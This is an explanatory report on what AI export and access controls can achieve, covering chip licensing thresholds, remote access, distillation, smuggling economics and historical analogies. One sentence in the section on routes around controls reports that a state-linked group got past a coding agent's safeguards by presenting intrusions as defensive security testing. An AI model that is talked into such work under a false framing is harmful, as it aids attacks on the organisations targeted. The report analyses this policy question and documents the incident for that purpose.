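# What AI access controls can achieve: cost, scale, delay, visibility and limits on the most dangerous users

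## What do AI access controls restrict, and what can they aim for?

An AI access control is a rule or company practice that restricts who may obtain AI chips or the files that make up a trained model, or who may use a model running on someone else's computers. Governments set some controls through export law, and AI companies set others through customer checks and terms of use. The best-documented controls are American. Since October 2022 the United States has limited the AI chips that Chinese companies can buy, and in June 2026 it applied export controls to an AI model for the first time. A control's restricted actors are the countries, companies, groups and people it targets. Because they range from a state with its own chip industry to a lone hacker, a measure that hampers the state may have no effect on the hacker.

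The most ambitious aim of an access control is denial, which means keeping a capability from an actor entirely and indefinitely. Denial almost never lasts against a determined state. But a control can also have smaller aims, such as making a capability more expensive or delaying when an actor gets it. Much of the dispute over whether controls "work" comes from people having different aims in mind.

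### Chips, weights and hosted models

Developers need compute, the computing power used to train and run AI models. Compute comes from specialised chips, which governments have found the easiest thing to control because they are physical, expensive and made by very few firms. American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, drawing on Stanford University's AI Index, reports that chips from US firms supplied 96 percent of the AI computing capacity counted by the index at the end of 2025, with Nvidia alone supplying 67 percent. The market for chipmaking machines is slightly less concentrated. The United States accounts for 41 percent of its value added, and Europe and Japan for 24 percent each, which is why the US government has needed Dutch and Japanese cooperation since 2022. Controlling both chips and the machines that make them limits China's ability to buy chips or build its own.

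Analysts use H100-equivalents to add up the computing power of different chips. One H100-equivalent is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100, so a chip half as fast counts as half. The unit is handy but crude, because it ignores memory and the links between chips, which can matter a good deal. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025) counts slower memory and weaker chip-to-chip links among the main handicaps of Huawei's Ascend chips. The brief comes from the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank that favours the controls.

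Model weights are the numbers a model learns in training. Anyone with a copy can run the model on their own hardware, so a developer controls its weights only as long as it keeps them secure. If the developer publishes them, the model becomes open-weight, meaning anyone can download it and the developer can't recall the copies. Governments have done little so far to restrict access to weights. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Biden administration's AI diffusion rule of January 2025 would have imposed the first export controls on weights. Baker McKenzie, another law firm, notes that these controls covered only certain closed-weight models. Under the Trump administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs US export controls, announced the rule's withdrawal two days before companies had to comply (*Department of Commerce Announces Rescission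 of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule*, 2025). BIS formally deleted the weights category only in November 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

Most people use hosted models, which they reach over the internet while the provider keeps the weights. The provider can check who a customer is (customer screening), log what the customer does, and close the account. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that a producing state can have such access withdrawn within days. In one rapid withdrawal, a US government order forced Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, to disable two models for every customer, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Even when a strong model is hosted, a user can collect its answers and train another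 model on them without access to the weights, a technique called distillation.

Similarly, a company can use chips without importing them by renting time on chips in another country over a network, which is called remote access. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, observed that under the October 2023 rules Chinese firms could still rent advanced chips from cloud providers, including American ones. That gap stayed largely open for another three years.

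### Licences, thresholds and end users

US export controls on chips mostly work by requiring a licence, the government's permission for a particular export. The review policy at the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) often determines the outcome before anyone applies. BIS refuses nearly everything under a "presumption of denial", weighs each application under case-by-case review, and grants most applications under a presumption of approval. BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022), the first big round of controls, set a presumption of denial for tools going to Chinese-owned advanced chip factories in China, and case-by-case review for tools going to multinationals' factories there. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) moved exports to China of Nvidia's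 H200, a stronger chip from the same family as the H100, from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review.

A performance threshold determines which products need a licence. The 2022 rule was based on a chip's processing speed and how fast it exchanged data with other chips. Nvidia responded by legally making versions for China with slower links, and BIS concluded that these were nearly as good for training AI. In October 2023 it dropped the link-speed test. Since then the main measure has been total processing performance, or TPP, which multiplies a chip's peak speed (in trillions of operations a second) by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives a TPP of roughly 15,800. As CSET explains, a data-centre chip needs a regular licence if its TPP reaches 4,800. It also needs one if its TPP reaches 1,600 and its performance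 density, meaning TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres, reaches 5.92. The density test stops buyers from buying many smaller modern chips instead, while exempting old, inefficient chips that don't worry US officials.

An end-user rule restricts sales according to who the buyer is. BIS's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) announced a worldwide licence requirement for any buyer that is headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in China or another country under a US arms embargo. According to CSET, BIS would probably refuse the export of an H100 to an Alibaba subsidiary in Saudi Arabia but approve the same chip for a Saudi subsidiary of the French company OVHcloud. By 2026 exporters were asking whether the requirement still applied everywhere, and BIS's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced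 Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that it did. BIS also keeps an Entity List of named organisations that need licences for goods others can buy freely.

Commerce can also impose a licence requirement on a single company by private letter. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, it had done so fairly regularly with chip exporters, but never as broadly as in the June 2026 order, which covered every foreign national, including those living in the United States.

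The main US steps since 2022 are these:

- October 2022: BIS restricts exports to China of advanced AI chips and the tools for making them.
- October 2023: BIS revises the chip thresholds and reaches Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries.
- January 2025: The Biden administration issues the AI diffusion rule, a worldwide licensing system for chips and some weights.
- April 2025: Washington requires a licence for Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to fit under the 2023 thresholds.
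- May 2025: BIS announces that it will rescind the diffusion rule and stops enforcing it.
- August 2025: President Trump authorises licensed H20 sales to China, as FDD notes.
- January 2026: BIS opens case-by-case review for H200 exports to China.
- May 2026: BIS confirms that Chinese-headquartered buyers need a licence wherever they are.
- June 2026: A directive bars foreign nationals from two Anthropic models from 12 to 30 June, by Digital Policy Alert's dates.
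- November 2026: BIS (2026) extends the chip controls to remote access through data centres in third countries.

Policy has tightened, loosened and tightened again, sometimes within a year. Anyone who measures the effect of the controls is therefore measuring several sets of rules, and a result from 2023 may be a poor guide to 2026.

### Five aims short of denial

The simplest aim is to raise cost, so that a restricted actor must spend more money, electricity or engineers' time, or take more legal risk, to get the same capability. FDD describes smuggled chips that reach China in small, irregular batches, often at large markups and without warranties. A rich buyer may pay the markup, so a higher price does not by itself mean fewer chips.

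Limiting scale means capping how much of a capability an actor can have. For chips, that amount can be counted in H100-equivalents. The January 2026 rule sets an explicit cap by requiring an exporter to certify that its total shipments of a chip to China and Macau will not exceed half of what it has shipped to customers in the United States. A country under such a cap can still train good models, but it may lack the compute to train the very largest ones or to serve hundreds of millions of users at once.

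The delay that matters is counterfactual delay, which is how much later an actor gets a capability than it would have without the control. Chipmaking tools are the clearest case. Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, has said that a network of more than 2,000 Chinese companies is working towards 70 percent self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. Martijn Rasser of the Special Competitive Studies Project, a US policy group, told The Cipher Brief, a national security publication, that this date is not credible for leading-edge chips, and the article points to the advanced manufacturing equipment that Chinese firms still cannot build. James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, expects China to get there eventually. If he is right, the tool controls delay a full domestic chip industry in China but do little to prevent one.

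Some controls mainly preserve visibility by keeping activity where a government or provider can observe it. The October 2023 package required exporters to notify BIS before they shipped a small number of high-end gaming chips to China, and BIS gave greater visibility into shipments as a reason. Most of those chips would go to gamers, but the notices would still let BIS see an unusual order.

The last aim is to keep out the highest-risk actors while letting others carry on. In 2022 Alan Estevez, then head of BIS, described his "north star" as keeping sensitive technology from China's "military, intelligence, and security services", a much narrower target than the Chinese economy. Developers of hosted models can pursue the same aim through trusted access, which gives approved users a capability that the public does not get. Fortune (2026) reported that during the June 2026 episode, Commerce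 let Anthropic release one of the two models, Mythos 5, to "certain trusted partners" before it lifted the general ban. Success depends on whether the control keeps out the few dangerous users and on how many harmless ones it shuts out with them.

### Where the aims pull apart

A control can meet one of these aims, such as delay, while failing at another, such as denial. During the Cold War, the United States and its allies used a joint committee, CoCom, to control exports to the Soviet bloc. In American Action Forum's reading, the controls delayed the bloc's acquisition of technology but did not prevent it.

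Using controls to delay China can also reduce Washington's visibility. A Chinese company that buys American chips leaves a trail of orders, licence applications and support requests, and Washington can see much less if the company buys from a self-sufficient domestic industry. Rasser concedes that a technologically autonomous China "poses a greater risk of strategic surprise", but argues that China would never have stayed dependent on Western technology anyway. If he is right, the controls have sacrificed little visibility that would have lasted, but they have sacrificed a lot if Chinese firms would otherwise have kept buying American chips for another decade.

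A rule can also give up some control over scale to gain some visibility. The January 2026 rule lets more powerful chips into China, and in exchange applicants must list the remote users of those chips in China and several other countries.

Hosted models raise the same problem, but sooner. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser, 2026) reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, the day after the June directive and advertised it as free of borders. For many customers, such a model is a good enough substitute for their purpose. Once they switch to a downloaded copy, their use also no longer appears in the provider's logs, such as the 30-day record Anthropic kept to investigate misuse of Fable 5.

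A cap on scale can miss the most dangerous users. Limiting a country to half the chips it wants will slow its largest training runs, but it will not hinder a small criminal group that needs one capable model for an afternoon.

### Two tests of success

Supporters of the controls tend to judge them by the smaller aims. Rasser told The Cipher Brief that "no export control regime is 100% leakproof" and that "the goal should be making evasion costly, risky, and limited in scale". FDD likewise says the aim "is not a perfect seal". Graylin and Rosenwasser instead ask whether the American lead grew, and conclude that three years of chip restrictions "did not open a durable Chinese gap; in fact, the gap narrowed".

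A control can delay developers even while their capability lag shrinks. The capability lag is the time between a level of performance first appearing at the frontier and another group of developers reaching it. Suppose, with invented figures, that Chinese developers trailed the frontier by eighteen months when a control began and by eight months three years later, but would have trailed by only three months at that point without the control. The lag has shrunk by ten months, but the control still adds five months of delay. Nobody can observe the three-month figure, so supporters of the control have to estimate it, and they have an obvious interest in a low number.

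The gap test at least uses observable evidence, though some of it is weaker than it looks. Graylin and Rosenwasser cite the rise of Chinese open-weight models on OpenRouter, a service that routes requests to many models, from under 2 percent of traffic in late 2024 to roughly 61 percent of usage among the top models in 2026. That is a striking change in what developers choose, but their choices reflect low prices and freely available weights as well as ability, so the figure does not show how far the Chinese models are behind the frontier.

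The supporters' test has the opposite weakness of being hard to fail. FDD treats the persistence of a black market as proof that the controls are effective. A black market is some evidence of this, since nobody smuggles what they can buy legally at the same price, but one that supplied every chip China wanted at a 10 percent markup would pass the same test. "Costly" and "limited in scale" need numbers before they can count for or against the controls.

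Critics can also fairly judge the controls by whether the United States has kept its lead, because officials have often stated that goal themselves. BIS justified the January 2026 rule by the need to maintain American "technological superiority", and CSET lists continued US military leadership among the Biden administration's objectives for the 2023 rules.

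## Why does complete denial so rarely last?

To deny an actor a capability completely, a government has to keep every route to it closed, while the actor needs only one. The actor could obtain chips, a finished model or the methods for building one. Chip controls don't stop anyone from downloading a publicly available model, and guarding one company's weights doesn't protect a rival's.

### The routes around a control

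Diversion moves controlled chips from a lawful sale to a forbidden buyer. It takes money, a front company in a country where the sale is legal, and someone willing to lie about where the chips will end up. A large Chinese AI company or a state agency can arrange this, though analysts disagree about how many chips arrive this way. A small criminal group could probably get a few chips, but it has little reason to do so when it can rent computing power.

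Remote access requires only an account and a way to pay, though since BIS's November 2026 rule a Chinese company without a licence also has to conceal its identity by using someone else's name. Users of hosted models can do the same. Anthropic does not offer its models in China, yet in 2025 a group that it linked to the Chinese state used its coding agent against roughly thirty organisations. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, the group got past the model's safeguards by presenting the work as defensive security testing.

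Domestic production is the slowest and most expensive route. A country needs chip factories, the machines to fill them, thousands of experienced engineers and many years of state funding. Of the countries US chip controls target, only China has a realistic chance of doing this at a scale that matters for AI.

Open-weight releases require the least effort from the actor, because another developer has already built the model. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the numbers that make up its weights). Downloading it is easy, but even when compressed to four bits per parameter, the weights take up 1.4 terabytes, about the combined memory of 18 H100 GPUs. A company or a state can get that much hardware, but a lone hacker would have to rent it.

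A substitute also has to be good enough for the job. Woodward and Rogoyski report a joint British and American government test of K3 on a simulated corporate network, where a full break-in takes 32 steps. K3 reached step 17 on average and finished once in ten attempts. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps, and the strongest of them finished six or seven times in ten. K3 is therefore a poor substitute for an attacker who needs a model to carry out the whole break-in, but a decent one for an attacker who only needs help with the early steps.

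An actor who steals a closed model's weights has the model itself. The theft takes a skilled intrusion or a cooperative insider, and *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) names competitors, states and major terrorist groups as the likely thieves. A stolen model of K3's size would fit on an ordinary external hard drive, but the thief would still need the chips to run it.

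To distill a model, an actor needs a base model, some compute and a great many answers from the stronger model, which usually means using many accounts under different names. This suits AI companies better than criminals. The technique can work well. In January 2025 the Chinese developer DeepSeek published a 32-billion-parameter model trained on answers from its own, far larger R1. The smaller model scored 62 percent on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, according to data from the research group Epoch AI. OpenAI's o1-mini had reached the same score four months earlier. Anthropic says Chinese developers have stayed close to the frontier partly by distilling American models on a large scale, though as a competitor it has an interest in that explanation.

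Finally, researchers can rediscover a method. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) cites an estimate that about half of the algorithmic innovations in Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took fewer than 8 H100-equivalents to develop. Many university groups could afford that, and Scher knows of no reliable way to detect clusters so small. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, and identifying the ones that fail takes far more compute. Chip controls therefore hinder testing ideas at scale much more than coming up with them.

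### How the routes add up

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a standard result from statistics to combine such routes. Give each route a yearly rate, λ. A rate of 0.5 means that, if this were the only route, the actor would wait two years on average for it to open. If the routes open independently of each other and their rates stay constant, then

total rate λ = λ₁ + λ₂ + … + λₙ

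expected wait = 1/λ years

and the chance that the actor still has no access after t years is e^(−λt).

Suppose, with invented figures, that a company could get a capability through diversion at a rate of 0.5 per year, remote access at 0.4, distillation at 0.3 and theft at 0.1. The rates add up to 1.3, so the expected wait is 1/1.3 years, or about 9 months. If the government closes diversion, the largest route, the total falls to 0.8 and the expected wait grows to 15 months.

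| Routes still open | Total yearly rate | Expected wait | Chance of no access after three years |
|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.3 | 9 months | 2% |
| Remote access, distillation, theft | 0.8 | 15 months | 9% |
| Distillation, theft | 0.4 | 2.5 years | 30% |
| Theft | 0.1 | 10 years | 74% |

Closing the largest route delays the actor by six months. Closing remote access as well adds another fifteen months, and then closing distillation adds seven and a half years. Stopping smugglers therefore achieves little while other routes stay open, but for the same reason, closing the last routes is very valuable. Even with all three closed, the actor has about a one in four chance of getting through within three years.

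The formula also shows why estimates of a single route can mislead. In this example, an agency that halved smuggling could truthfully report a success, but the expected wait would rise only from about 9 months to 11.

Real routes are rarely independent. Two independent routes that each open at a rate of 0.5 a year give an expected wait of one year. But if both depend on the same broker, who smuggles chips and also rents out servers, they both open when the broker sets up in business. There is then only one route, and the expected wait is two years. Adding the rates in this case makes the control look weaker than it is. It also hides the best remedy, which is to arrest the broker and so close both routes, since closing only one would not lengthen the wait.

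Shared causes can hurt the government too. A state determined to catch up will put more effort into smuggling, theft and domestic production at the same time. When one route closes, people and money move to the others. If closing diversion in the example raised the combined rate of the remaining routes from 0.8 to 1.0, the wait would be 12 months instead of 15.

The assumption of constant rates is no safer. It means an actor's chance of success next month does not depend on how long it has been trying. That may be roughly right for a thief waiting for a careless employee, but it is wrong for a country building a chip industry, which has almost no chance of finishing in its first year and a much better one in its fifteenth. Commey points out that when one task must follow another, their durations add up and the simple formula no longer describes the wait. For AI, rates also change because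 any given capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce.

### Why a fixed capability gets easier to reach

Training an image classifier to 93 percent accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. Pilz and colleagues attribute such falls to two trends. The performance of AI chips per dollar doubled about every two years, and better algorithms halved the compute needed for this task about every nine months. Together these trends would halve the cost roughly every six and a half months, a 160-fold fall over four years, which is close to the actual 200-fold fall.

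Their model is short. A budget of i dollars buys an amount of compute, f_h(i), and algorithms turn that compute into performance:

p = f_a(f_h(i))

Chips and algorithms both improve over time, which has two effects. In what the paper calls the access effect, reaching a given performance costs less each year, so more actors can afford it. In the performance effect, a given budget buys better performance each year. A developer with a large budget therefore keeps advancing while others reach its earlier performance. In practice, the leaders also raise their spending faster than anyone else, which widens the gap.

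A government cannot expect to keep a fixed capability, such as writing a working attack for a known software flaw, away from others for long. But an actor with little compute will probably stay behind the frontier for as long as the frontier keeps moving. A limit on compute can therefore still matter in a rivalry between states, where relative strength counts, even after it has stopped mattering for a particular dangerous task.

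The leaders' advantage shrinks where performance has a ceiling. Software for reading handwritten digits passed 99 percent accuracy in the early 2000s, so the best developers could barely improve and everyone else caught up. Pilz and colleagues worry most about ceilings in areas where attack is easier than defence, because a defender cannot count on having a better model than the attacker.

Newer estimates for language models show compute requirements falling even faster. Epoch AI finds that the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls about sixfold each year. If a training run takes 10,000 H100-equivalents today (again an invented figure), at that pace the same result would take about 1,700 next year, 280 the year after and 46 the year after that. An enforcement agency might notice 10,000 missing chips but would be very unlikely to notice 46.

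A small developer may not see the full sixfold fall, because Epoch's figure comes from frontier models. Scher cites research showing that the benefit of several of the most important algorithmic advances depends on the scale of training. Running models is also getting cheaper. *The Price of Progress* (2025), from researchers at MIT and elsewhere, finds that the price of a given level of benchmark performance falls by a factor of 5 to 10 each year.

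This process ends with a model that runs on a home computer. In August 2025 Epoch AI compared the best open models that fit on a single top gaming chip, such as Nvidia's RTX 5090, with the best models of any kind. Such a chip cost under $2,500 and could hold a model of about 40 billion parameters. The small models trailed the best models by 6 to 12 months on average. The lag was 7.4 months on GPQA Diamond and 12.4 months on LM Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers.

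The longer lag on LM Arena suggests that the shorter ones may be underestimates, since developers can tune small models for well-known tests. Epoch AI says the lag in real use may be somewhat longer than its estimate. That estimate also describes mid-2025, and Epoch's newer ones cover open-weight models of every size, most of which are too large for any gaming chip. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the best of them four months behind closed models on its general index, and its *Open-weight models* page gives a gap of six to seven months on cyber tasks as of October. K3 has 70 times as many parameters as the RTX 5090 could hold, so someone with a gaming computer has to wait longer than these figures suggest.

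Puri (2026), in *Small models, big threats*, measured the same trend by how large a model has to be to reach a given score. Using results for more than 5,000 open models, the paper finds that the necessary size fell more than tenfold in a year. The data come from a public leaderboard that stopped taking new results in early 2025, so they are older than the paper's date suggests.

Puri, a researcher at RAND, also estimated the computing needed for disinformation, targeted phishing, voice-cloning fraud and deepfakes, basing each campaign on a real case. Ten V100s, an old Nvidia data-centre chip that export controls do not cover, would be enough for every campaign in the study. It remains unproven that models small enough to run on those chips do all these jobs well. Lowering the control thresholds to cover such attacks would still be a poor answer, because ordinary uses such as predicting protein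 structures or transcribing customer calls took more computing than the attacks did and would be caught first.

### Encryption and uranium

US export controls on encryption are the classic example of a control that failed. In the early 1990s the government treated strong encryption as a munition, and companies could generally export only software with keys of up to 40 bits, short enough for an intelligence agency to break. But strong encryption requires only mathematics and a modest amount of code. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, a free program for encrypting email, and copies soon spread abroad. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years before dropping the case in 1996. Supporters later printed PGP's source code as a book and exported it, and volunteers in Europe scanned it back into computers.

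Meanwhile, foreign companies sold strong encryption, and the weak version stopped being useful. In 1995 a French researcher broke a 40-bit key in eight days using spare computing time on other people's machines. For much of the 1990s the controls still left ordinary customers abroad with weaker web browsers, but anyone with a serious reason to hide their messages could use PGP. The US government lifted most of the restrictions in January 2000.

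An open-weight model is as easy to copy as PGP and as hard to recall. But unlike PGP, the largest models need expensive hardware, so chip controls can restrict access to them in a way that encryption controls never could.

Uranium enrichment spread much more slowly. Natural uranium contains only 0.7 percent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction, and a bomb usually needs about 90 percent. Enrichment plants can separate uranium-235 by spinning uranium gas at very high speed in thousands of centrifuges. Countries with the technology kept the designs secret, and after India's nuclear test in 1974 the main exporters formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group to coordinate their controls on equipment.

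The technology spread despite the controls. Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working for a Dutch subcontractor of the enrichment company Urenco, returned to Pakistan in 1975 with centrifuge designs and a list of suppliers. Pakistan bought many of the parts from European firms, could enrich uranium to weapons grade by the mid-1980s and tested nuclear weapons in 1998. Khan's network later sold centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

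Even so, Pakistan took about a decade despite having stolen drawings, and Libya gave up its programme in 2003 without ever having a working enrichment plant. Nobody can say exactly how much of that delay came from the controls and how much from the difficulty of building centrifuges. Each probably increased the effect of the other, since being unable to buy a part matters more to an actor that struggles to make it.

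Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, argue that governments could track chips as the physical input to AI, much as they track uranium for nuclear weapons. They want to use this mainly against terrorist groups and small pariah states, where the comparison is most convincing. But the amount of enriched uranium in a bomb depends on physics and changes little, and International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors work with a fixed threshold of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The number of chips needed for a given AI capability may fall sixfold in a year, so inspectors would have to look for smaller and smaller quantities to keep that capability out of reach.

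### The machine China could not buy

Extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines are the strongest counterexample, because China, a rich and determined state, has been denied them for seven years. Lithography machines use light to print circuit patterns onto silicon, and the most precise ones use EUV light. In 2019 the US government pressed the Dutch government to block the sale of an EUV machine to China. According to *A forecast of Chinese DUV and EUV photolithography progress* (Low, Turner and Dean, 2026), export controls have kept every EUV machine out of the country since.

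This record came into question in June 2026. *ASML denies selling advanced chip machine to China* (IO+, 2026) reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, had told ASML that one of its EUV machines might have reached China. ASML denied it, and *How the ASML China EUV saga points to tougher reality* (Liu, 2026) said the rumour was met with ridicule.

Denial has held this long partly because the Dutch company ASML is the only commercial maker of EUV machines, so a government that wants to stop sales needs the cooperation of only ASML and the Netherlands. A competitor would have to reproduce a machine with more than 100,000 components, and ASML itself relies on 5,100 suppliers. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, argued in *US says ASML's top chip tool may be in China* that the company already had 80 percent of what it needed from decades of earlier work, yet producing the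 EUV light still took another 20 years. Fouquet has reason to stress how hard the machine is to copy, but Chinese engineers have also had no finished machine to take apart.

Smuggling one of ASML's advanced chipmaking machines would be extremely difficult. According to PhoneArena's *US is worried that China got its hands on advanced chipmaking tool*, the machine weighs 180 tons and is about the size of a school bus, and a standard model costs $180 million to $250 million. It ships in pieces, which ASML's engineers assemble at the buyer's factory. The owner then depends on ASML for maintenance and spare parts, so a stolen machine would not run well for long. A smuggled H100, by contrast, works as soon as someone plugs it into a suitable server.

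The task also has not become easier. Printing the circuits of a 5-nanometre chip (the label names a generation of chips, and smaller numbers are newer) takes much the same precision today as it did in 2019. Denying access to the machine has therefore not been undermined by a sixfold yearly fall like the one in what it takes to train a given model.

China can still make advanced chips without the machine, however. Its factories use an older kind of lithography, immersion deep ultraviolet (DUV), which focuses light through a layer of water. Low and colleagues say China imported about 180 DUV machines between 2021 and 2024. By printing a pattern in several passes, the factories can make 7-nanometre chips, which the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC put into production in 2018. TSMC has since reached 2 nanometres. So even here, denying China the machine has delayed its progress in chipmaking rather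 than stopped it.

China is now developing both immersion DUV and EUV machines. In July 2026, Reuters reported that Aishengna, a state-owned company in Shanghai, was leading an effort to manufacture immersion DUV machines, with about five planned for 2026 and 20 for 2027. A summary of the news on Euronext added that the machines still lagged on performance and reliability and needed more testing before mass production. PhoneArena cites a December 2025 Reuters report that former ASML engineers had built an EUV prototype in China. In October 2026, the Chinese startup Langdao Silex showed a prototype EUV light source and promised a commercial version within three to five years. *China talks up EUV progress, but gap with ASML remains wide* (Jo, 2026) found that the light source's reported performance fell far short of commercial needs, and that experts doubted China could develop a viable EUV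 machine within the next decade.

The forecasts disagree partly because they measure different things. The chip analyst Dylan Patel expects China to have "pre-commercial" EUV tools by 2030. Low and colleagues' starting estimate for large-scale commercial use is the late 2030s. Both could be right, since ASML shipped its first EUV tools in 2006 and chipmakers did not use EUV for commercial production until 2019. But the later date is based on ASML's history alone, and China can learn from ASML's choices and spend more freely.

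Allies may stop cooperating on a ban before its target overcomes the technical barriers. The MATCH Act, a bill before the US Congress, would ban the sale of immersion DUV machines to five leading Chinese chip companies. Tom's Hardware reports that it would also ban servicing the machines they already have, and give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt matching rules. In November 2026 the Dutch government called the bill's reach over ASML unacceptable between partners (Stanciuc, 2026, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*). A week later the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, told parliament that the country "will not be dictated to" (Quell, 2026, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*). The dispute concerns older machines, but the ban on EUV sales also depends on Dutch export licences.

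## How much do controls raise the cost of getting advanced AI?

Getting round a control usually takes money, effort or legal risk. Smuggled chips sell for more than legal ones, and the chips China makes for itself are worse for the money. Evading the law can also mean paying brokers, committing fraud and risking prison. Someone who wants forbidden help from a hosted model has to work to get past its safeguards. An actor will normally choose whichever suitable route takes the least money, effort and risk, so a control makes access only as expensive or difficult as the easiest route still open.

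### The price of a smuggled chip

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) suggests that smuggled chips resold for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price in 2024 and 2025. Few cases support that range. Epoch gives both prices for only two brokers. One resold about $50 million worth of chips for $103 million, about 2.1 times as much, and the other resold $180 million worth for $230 million, about 1.3 times.

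Prices in 2026 went far beyond that range. The best-documented product is the B300 server, which holds eight of Nvidia's most powerful chips. Pan, Mo and Chen (2026) reported its prices in late 2025 and April 2026 for Reuters. The June price is a Financial Times figure cited by James (2026) in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*. The October price comes from 财经杂志's *倒卖B300*, an investigation by the Chinese business magazine Caijing, and the November price from Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*. The December price comes from a South China Morning Post report cited by 方 (2026) in *美封殺AI算力 輝達伺服器傳中國黑市炒至300萬美元*.

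| Date | Price of one B300 server in China | Multiple of the US price |
|---|---|---|
| Late 2025 | 4 million yuan ($0.6 million) | 1.2 |
| April 2026 | 7 million yuan ($1 million) | 1.9 |
| June 2026 | over 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) | 2 |
| October 2026 | over 17 million yuan ($2.5 million) | 4.6 |
| November 2026 | $2.8 million | 5.1 |
| December 2026 | $3 million | 5.5 |

The multiples assume a US price of $500,000 in late 2025 and $550,000 after that. The Financial Times put the US price closer to $400,000, according to 鉅亨網's *#B300 新聞*, a Taiwanese news digest. At that price, the June multiple would be about 2.8.

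The later figures are mostly asking prices, which may be well above what buyers paid. Caijing followed a broker who spent two months hunting for B300s in Shenzhen without closing a deal. When the broker went to a hotel where a server owner was supposedly staying, forty or fifty other middlemen were already waiting outside. By December, Shenzhen dealers said the B300 had sold out and buyers would have to settle for older chips.

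One reported contract points to a similar markup. According to documents seen by Bloomberg, Moonshot AI, the developer of Kimi K3, agreed in August to rent 32 B300 servers in China. 鉅亨網 reports that the servers' stated value was 350 percent above the US price, or 4.5 times as much. *Documents show Moonshot AI renting Nvidia B300 servers in China* (Stan, 2026) reports that Moonshot disputes the documents.

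The export rules alone cannot explain the increase, because the B300 was already off limits to China in late 2025, when the markup was only about 20 percent. Pan and colleagues' sources attributed the increase to a crackdown on smuggling, especially the prosecution in March of a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro, but they also described a rush for computing power among Chinese technology companies. How much each contributed is unknown.

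Older and smaller hardware also became more expensive. James reported in June that servers with the five-year-old A100 chip had tripled in price to as much as $82,000. Nvidia's RTX 6000 Pro, a desktop workstation card, rose from about 50,000 yuan at the start of the year to as much as 130,000, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia's banned AI servers are selling for $1.1 million*.

Renting spreads the cost of a server over time. In April a B300 server in China rented for up to 190,000 yuan a month on a one-year contract, so a customer could rent for about three years before spending as much as the server costs to buy. Rents in China and the US diverged after BIS restricted remote access in November. 方 reports that B300 rents in China rose by nearly 10 percent in about two weeks, while US rents fell from $7.72 an hour in October to $7.19 in late November.

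The new rule probably contributed to both changes. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that sellers are offering thousands of B300s meant for data centres that serve Chinese companies, and that Asian data centres are looking for American tenants. The rule made computing power scarcer for Chinese customers and more plentiful for everyone else.

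### Losses, brokers and legal risk

A buyer who pays in advance also pays for chips that never arrive:

cost per delivered chip = resale price ÷ share of chips that arrive

Suppose a buyer pays 1.75 times the list price, the middle of Epoch's range, and customs officers seize 10 percent of the chips. The buyer pays for all the chips but receives only 90 percent of them, so each delivered chip costs 1.75/0.9, or about 1.94, times the list price. If officers seized 30 percent, each would cost 2.5 times the list price.

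The formula applies only when the buyer bears the loss. A smuggler who gets paid on delivery has to cover seizures out of the selling price, so dividing that price by the share that arrives would count the seizures twice. The October price in the table, for instance, is for servers already in Shenzhen, so it needs no adjustment.

Buyers can pay less by ordering ahead. Caijing saw a September contract for B300 servers at 10.3 million yuan each, with delivery in four to eight weeks. At the time, a server available immediately cost over 15 million. The discount of about a third compensates the buyer for waiting and for the chance that the seller never delivers.

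That chance is considerable when prices are rising. The contract set a penalty of 30 percent if the seller sold the servers to someone else. One broker gave the example of a seller who agrees to a price of 7 million yuan but could sell the server for 13 million when it arrives. The seller can pay the 2.1 million penalty and still make 3.9 million more than by honoring the contract. The buyer also can't count on a court to enforce a contract for smuggled goods.

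Some buyers lose their entire payment. In another deal that Caijing examined, for memory modules, an intermediary took more than 8 million yuan and fled abroad, and the buyer bore the loss. Brokers' fees are much smaller, and one broker expected about $5,000 per server.

Smuggled servers also come without Nvidia's service or support, but GamersNexus' *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025) found that independent repair shops in China fix banned chips.

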